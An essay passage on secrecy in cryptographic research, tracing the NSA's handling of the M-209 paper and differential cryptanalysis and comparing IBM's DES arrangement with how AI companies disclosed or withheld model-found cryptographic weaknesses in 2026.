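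A man whom Morris called "a retired gentleman from Virginia" came to lunch. He told them that publication was legal and that many people at the agency, himself included, thought it harmless. He said that the NSA did not care about the M-209, but that Reeds's method also worked on systems that particular governments were still using. The three decided to postpone the paper, and it never appeared.

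The NSA's request had a more definite basis here than any on record for the T attack, since it concerned foreign machines then in use. The public also lost less from the silence, because no one was asking it to trust the M-209 and the authors were not selling a product whose design they refused to explain. Reeds lost the most, since he had contributed the central idea and, as an assistant professor, needed publications. Ritchie says none of them regretted the choice. Morris, who later became chief scientist at the government's National Computer Security Center, still advised against publication around the time he retired.

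Withholding one paper by agreement is far easier than withholding a whole field's research. Bobby Ray Inman, who became director of the NSA in 1977, set up a system in which researchers could voluntarily submit papers for review before publication. It lasted about a decade and then "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied, he told Stanford Magazine for its article *Keeping Secrets* (2014). He also said the damage was smaller than he had feared, because few customers outside governments wanted strong encryption and less foreign traffic became unreadable than the agency had projected. Inman was talking about the spread of good ciphers, not of attacks, but his experience is a reason not to take an agency's forecast of harm at face value.

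Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues in *Lessons from Suppressing Research* (2011) that the review system failed even to slow research and that the NSA "won by losing". Civilian cryptography may have made eavesdropping harder, but it also protected the country. In the 1990s, for instance, criminals copied the identities of mobile phones so that drug dealers could call anonymously, until cryptographic authentication stopped this kind of attack.

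The T attack is a partial exception to Bellovin's argument, because the secrecy did work for 16 years. It covered one technique, known to a small group with contractual and patriotic reasons to stay quiet, at a time when hardly anyone else was looking. Around 1990, Bellovin himself devised a way to plant false entries in the internet's address system, and he shared it only with trusted colleagues and an emergency response team. Attackers eventually learned of it through a leak, a theft or independent rediscovery and used it, and Bellovin concluded that his silence had mainly delayed the countermeasures. DES avoided that delay because its countermeasure was in place before the silence began, but the designers of FEAL and Khafre had to wait until somebody broke their ciphers.

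## Does the case support secrecy about dangerous AI research?

People who argue about secrecy in science usually mention differential cryptanalysis in a sentence or two, alongside other examples, and rarely base an argument on it alone. Its most developed use is as a counterexample to a 1989 essay's claim that secrecy ruins the institutions that practise it.

### An answer to Kantrowitz

In *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued that secret research programmes gradually get worse at research. Outside experts cannot point out mistakes or help settle technical disputes, so whoever has more political weight tends to win those disputes. Secrecy also hides waste and favouritism from anyone who might object. Kantrowitz accepted that secrecy can work well for a few years in an emergency, because new recruits bring the habits of open science. But he thought those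 habits wear off, and that a country which keeps its research secret for decades falls behind a more open rival.

Kantrowitz also turned one of the NSA's arguments against the agency. Inman, its former director, had objected to open research in cryptography partly because it would show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz reasoned that the agency must therefore believe secret programmes abroad would miss things that a handful of open researchers could find, and that the same might be true of American programmes. He wrote this a year before Biham and Shamir published, so he could not have used the T attack as an example. IBM's failure to protect the S-boxes against linear cryptanalysis fits his argument quite well.

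Advocates of secrecy have since cited the T attack against him, along with the nuclear physicists whose restraint in publishing may have helped the Manhattan Project stay ahead. They add that the NSA has worked in secret for decades without any obvious decline, and that listing secrecy's costs does not show that they outweigh its benefits. The most careful form of their argument is that information should be released in whatever way helps well-meaning people more than malicious ones. That often means publishing, for instance when attackers already know the result, but sometimes it means telling only the people who defend against attacks.

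The DES case is weak evidence against Kantrowitz. IBM's researchers worked on the cipher in secret for only a few years, a period in which he expected secrecy to succeed. The NSA would make a better test because it was more than twenty years old by 1974. But the T attack counts as a success for the NSA's research only if the agency discovered the attack itself, and no public document shows that it did. The agency's 16 years of silence show that it could keep a secret, but Kantrowitz's claim was about how well secret organisations do research.

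Some admirers of the NSA put its lead over public cryptography at about 30 years. Sceptics find three years plausible for the field as a whole and ten for a neglected speciality. They point to Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA promoted, in which outside researchers soon noticed a probable back door. The T attack stayed unpublished for about 15 years, longer than the sceptics' ten but only half the admirers' 30. It was also a single technique, so it is weak evidence of the agency's lead elsewhere or today. If IBM found the attack without help, as its staff said, then a company laboratory had caught up with the agency on this point by 1974.

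### What closed AI research is meant to prevent

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI developer OpenAI, wrote in a 2016 email that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He feared that publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe system. He thought sharing research was the right strategy in the meantime because it helped with recruitment.

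Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, made a narrower proposal in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). Interpretability is the study of what happens inside AI systems, and Soares supports it as a way to make them safer. But someone who understands a system well may also be able to build a more capable one. He therefore encouraged researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance what AI can do.

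In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe suggest assessing such proposals by asking whether publishing a result would help attackers or defenders more. The answer depends partly on whether an adequate defence is possible and whether attackers would discover the result anyway. Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, who can then fix it, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn that AI researchers cannot assume the same about their own field.

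Whether IBM's silence supports secrecy about dangerous AI research depends on whether one considers only DES users, who were already protected against differential cryptanalysis, or also the designers of FEAL and Khafre, who had no defence against it.

Soares's worry is harder to compare with DES. The S-boxes protected anyone who used the cipher as published, but no similar fix protects the public if an insight allows several companies to build dangerous systems sooner. This strengthens the case for silence, but silence is also much harder to achieve. The NSA kept most of its advantage as long as most foreign designers didn't know about the T attack, while a single reckless developer might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

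There are good reasons to doubt that anyone could contain AI research for long. Nuclear weapon designs were easier to keep secret because outsiders could not easily rediscover them through their own experiments, and censors could recognise the dangerous details. The designs were also useless without enriched uranium or plutonium. AI researchers, by contrast, move between competing companies and take their knowledge with them. The same finding can be harmless or dangerous depending on its use, and developers can rent computing power.

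The lack of a physical bottleneck may matter less than it seems. The most advanced AI systems need more computing power than most groups can afford. The T attack had no such bottleneck, since anyone could study the published S-boxes with pencil and paper, but it still stayed secret for 16 years, probably largely because so few people were looking. Far more people are looking in AI research, and since 2026 they have had AI systems to help them.

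### What AI companies disclosed in 2026

In 2026, AI companies had to decide what to do with their own hazardous discoveries, including several in cryptography. Anthropic made or helped make all the decisions below.

| Discovery or ability | Who had it first | What the public got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills | Selected organisations, from April | A model of the same class with added safeguards, in June |
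| An attack on the signature scheme HAWK | HAWK's designers, in June; the US government and industry partners also received advance copies | The full paper and demonstration code, on 28 July |
| An attack on a shortened version of the cipher AES | The US government and industry partners | The full paper and a record of the model's reasoning, on 28 July |
| Weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet | The US government | Confirmation that they exist, on 2 and 5 December, without the methods or the names of the algorithms |

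Project Glasswing, the restricted release of the AI model Mythos Preview, was meant to let defenders secure their software first. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) notes that the model found flaws in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, two widely used encryption libraries. These were programming errors, which the maintainers could correct without changing the underlying ciphers. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the research group Epoch AI (2026) concluded that the model was a real advance in exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

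IBM gave every customer the defence and kept the attack secret, whereas Glasswing gave some defenders the means to find attacks and left everyone else waiting for repairs, which can be slow. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) acknowledges that models now find so many bugs that the people who check and fix them struggle to keep up, so early access helps only if someone has time to act on what the models find.

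The July results were much easier to publish. NIST was considering HAWK, a method for signing digital messages, as a standard, but nobody depended on it yet. Anthropic reports that its attack halves HAWK's effective key size. Breaking the versions intended for use would still be impractical, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to provide the intended security, and small keys were one of its attractions. According to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026), the designers withdrew it in July. Openness exposed a weak design before anyone relied on it, as it could have done with FEAL.

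AES, the cipher that replaced DES as the federal standard, has at least ten rounds, and the attack reaches only seven. It is at least 200 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind, but it still needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen plaintexts, 2⁵⁸ times as many as Biham and Shamir needed for their already impractical attack on DES. Anthropic ended its report by asking what researchers should do if a model found attacks that mattered immediately in the real world.

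Anthropic soon faced a version of that question. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. According to its notice, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the internet's cryptography while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

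### How closely does this resemble DES?

The joint statement does not mention DES, but the December arrangement resembles IBM's. In both cases, private researchers found a mathematical method of attack, the US government helped decide what the public would be told, and the public received a defence without the reasons for it. The cases differ in how long the secret can last and in its purpose.

Far more people already know that a secret exists than in the 1970s, when outsiders learned only that IBM was withholding something about the design of DES. In 2026 rumours were circulating before either announcement. On 28 November Cook (2026), in *Cryptography in the Age of AI*, discussed speculation that AI companies were withholding results too dangerous to publish, and gave a reason to doubt it. A week later the companies confirmed that they were withholding some. At least two companies and the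 US government know about the weaknesses, and Tsai quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, as saying that his company "were briefed on something". British officials also confirmed the existence of an undisclosed discovery. These people may not all know the methods, but each briefing makes a leak more likely.

Some of the rumours concerned a different result. Martin (2026), in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, reports two weeks of speculation, including false claims that the RSA method had been broken. Anthropic then published four papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. One paper described better ways for a future quantum computer to attack two of those standards, though not by enough to threaten them. The other three supported the security of lattice-based methods. The company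 was therefore publishing some of its cryptographic results while withholding others, and the joint statement says the two sets are unrelated.

In 1974, anyone who wanted the T attack had to get it from a person or a document, or work it out, so IBM only had to guard its papers and trust its staff. In 2026, someone who gained access to a sufficiently capable model might be able to use it to rediscover the weakness. AI companies have therefore tightened security around their strongest models and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

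Legal enforcement looks weaker than it was for IBM, which was under a patent secrecy order and needed export licences. The joint statement describes consultation with the government but mentions no order. A ban on publication would probably face a constitutional challenge, because federal courts held in *Bernstein v. United States* (1996) and *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 makes an exception to the usual freedom to publish for nuclear weapons data, which it treats as secret from the moment someone produces them.

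This could change. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts oppose possible controls on such research and say the controls would harm national security. Anthropic and OpenAI take a similar position in their statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Their position is consistent with withholding the methods, because researchers can keep looking for weaknesses without publishing all of them. But if adversaries will find the weaknesses anyway, withholding the methods can only delay them.

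### How much time does secrecy buy?

The HAWK attack is the best public evidence on how quickly rivals can repeat such discoveries. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it on 28 July. An anonymous preprint dated 17 July had already described another attack on HAWK. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* reports that Hengyi Luo later presented this second attack on a NIST mailing list as the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, with little human guidance. This attack is weaker than Anthropic's and uses different mathematics, which suggests independent rediscovery rather than a leak. It appeared within weeks, compared with the 14 years it took for the first ideas of differential cryptanalysis to reappear in public.

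The weakness in HAWK may have been unusually easy to rediscover. NIST had asked researchers to examine the part of HAWK's mathematics that contained it, and two researchers had proved in 2025 that a certain kind of symmetry would weaken the scheme. Mythos Preview found the symmetry in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), points out that the attack used known tools more thoroughly and needed no fundamentally new mathematics. A discovery that required a new idea might stay secret for longer.

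The December announcement may involve another rediscovery, because Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately. But the companies are withholding the details and exact dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether both found the same weaknesses or how far apart the discoveries were. According to the statement, "American labs are not the only research labs". It would be unwise to plan on secrecy lasting anything like IBM's 16 years, and a few months may be more realistic.

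Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast the defence can spread. IBM was lucky that it could change the S-boxes before selling any chips. In 2026 the vulnerable methods are already in use across the internet. The companies say that the weaknesses do not affect the existing replacements, so officials can tell people what to install without explaining the attack. But installing the replacements takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought their own migration forward by several years and still expect it to last into the first half of 2027. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that Cloudflare has moved its target for full post-quantum protection from 2029 to 2027. Even a quick migration cannot protect messages that an adversary has already recorded and may decrypt later.

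A defence of this kind also reveals more than the S-boxes did. In March 2027, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain certificate keys based on elliptic curves, a common form of public-key cryptography. Prince advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Neither fact identifies the weakness, and Chrome's developers may have had other reasons for the change, but a capable attacker could use such hints to decide where to look. Outsiders who studied the DES tables in 1976 could see that they had a structure, but had no comparable hint about the attack.

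Asking millions of people to act without an explanation also leaves them unable to judge how serious the threat is. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) contrasts two government announcements made on the same day. In one, the NSA described a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, while in the other, the NSA and two other federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the conflicting warnings rattled markets. Outsiders could not check which announcement was closer to the truth, much as critics of DES could not tell whether to believe what the NSA said about the S-boxes, although DES users did not have to do anything in response.

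### Whose interest does the secrecy serve?

IBM and the NSA kept differential cryptanalysis secret to protect a national advantage. American codebreakers benefited as long as foreign ciphers stayed weak, so the agency had no reason to set a date for disclosure. A company that withholds an attack while people replace a vulnerable system has less reason to stay silent as the replacement proceeds, much like a software company that delays publishing a flaw until it has distributed a fix. A group that keeps AI research closed to prevent a catastrophe may never find it safe to disclose.

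Outsiders will find these motives hard to separate. The NSA is urging everyone to abandon the weak cryptography, but it also breaks foreign codes and could use the weaknesses against anyone who migrates late. No public evidence shows that it is doing so, and a rapid migration would leave it fewer foreign systems to exploit, at least where foreigners follow the same advice. The companies also gain by appearing responsible and avoiding blame for an attack. The Rupture Brief objects that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the private property of two companies and the officials they consult.

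The joint statement gives no date for publishing the methods. If the companies publish them once most systems have migrated, the secrecy will have served its stated purpose of protecting users. If they still withhold the methods after that, this purpose will no longer explain the secrecy, and the arrangement will look much more like the one IBM made in 1974.
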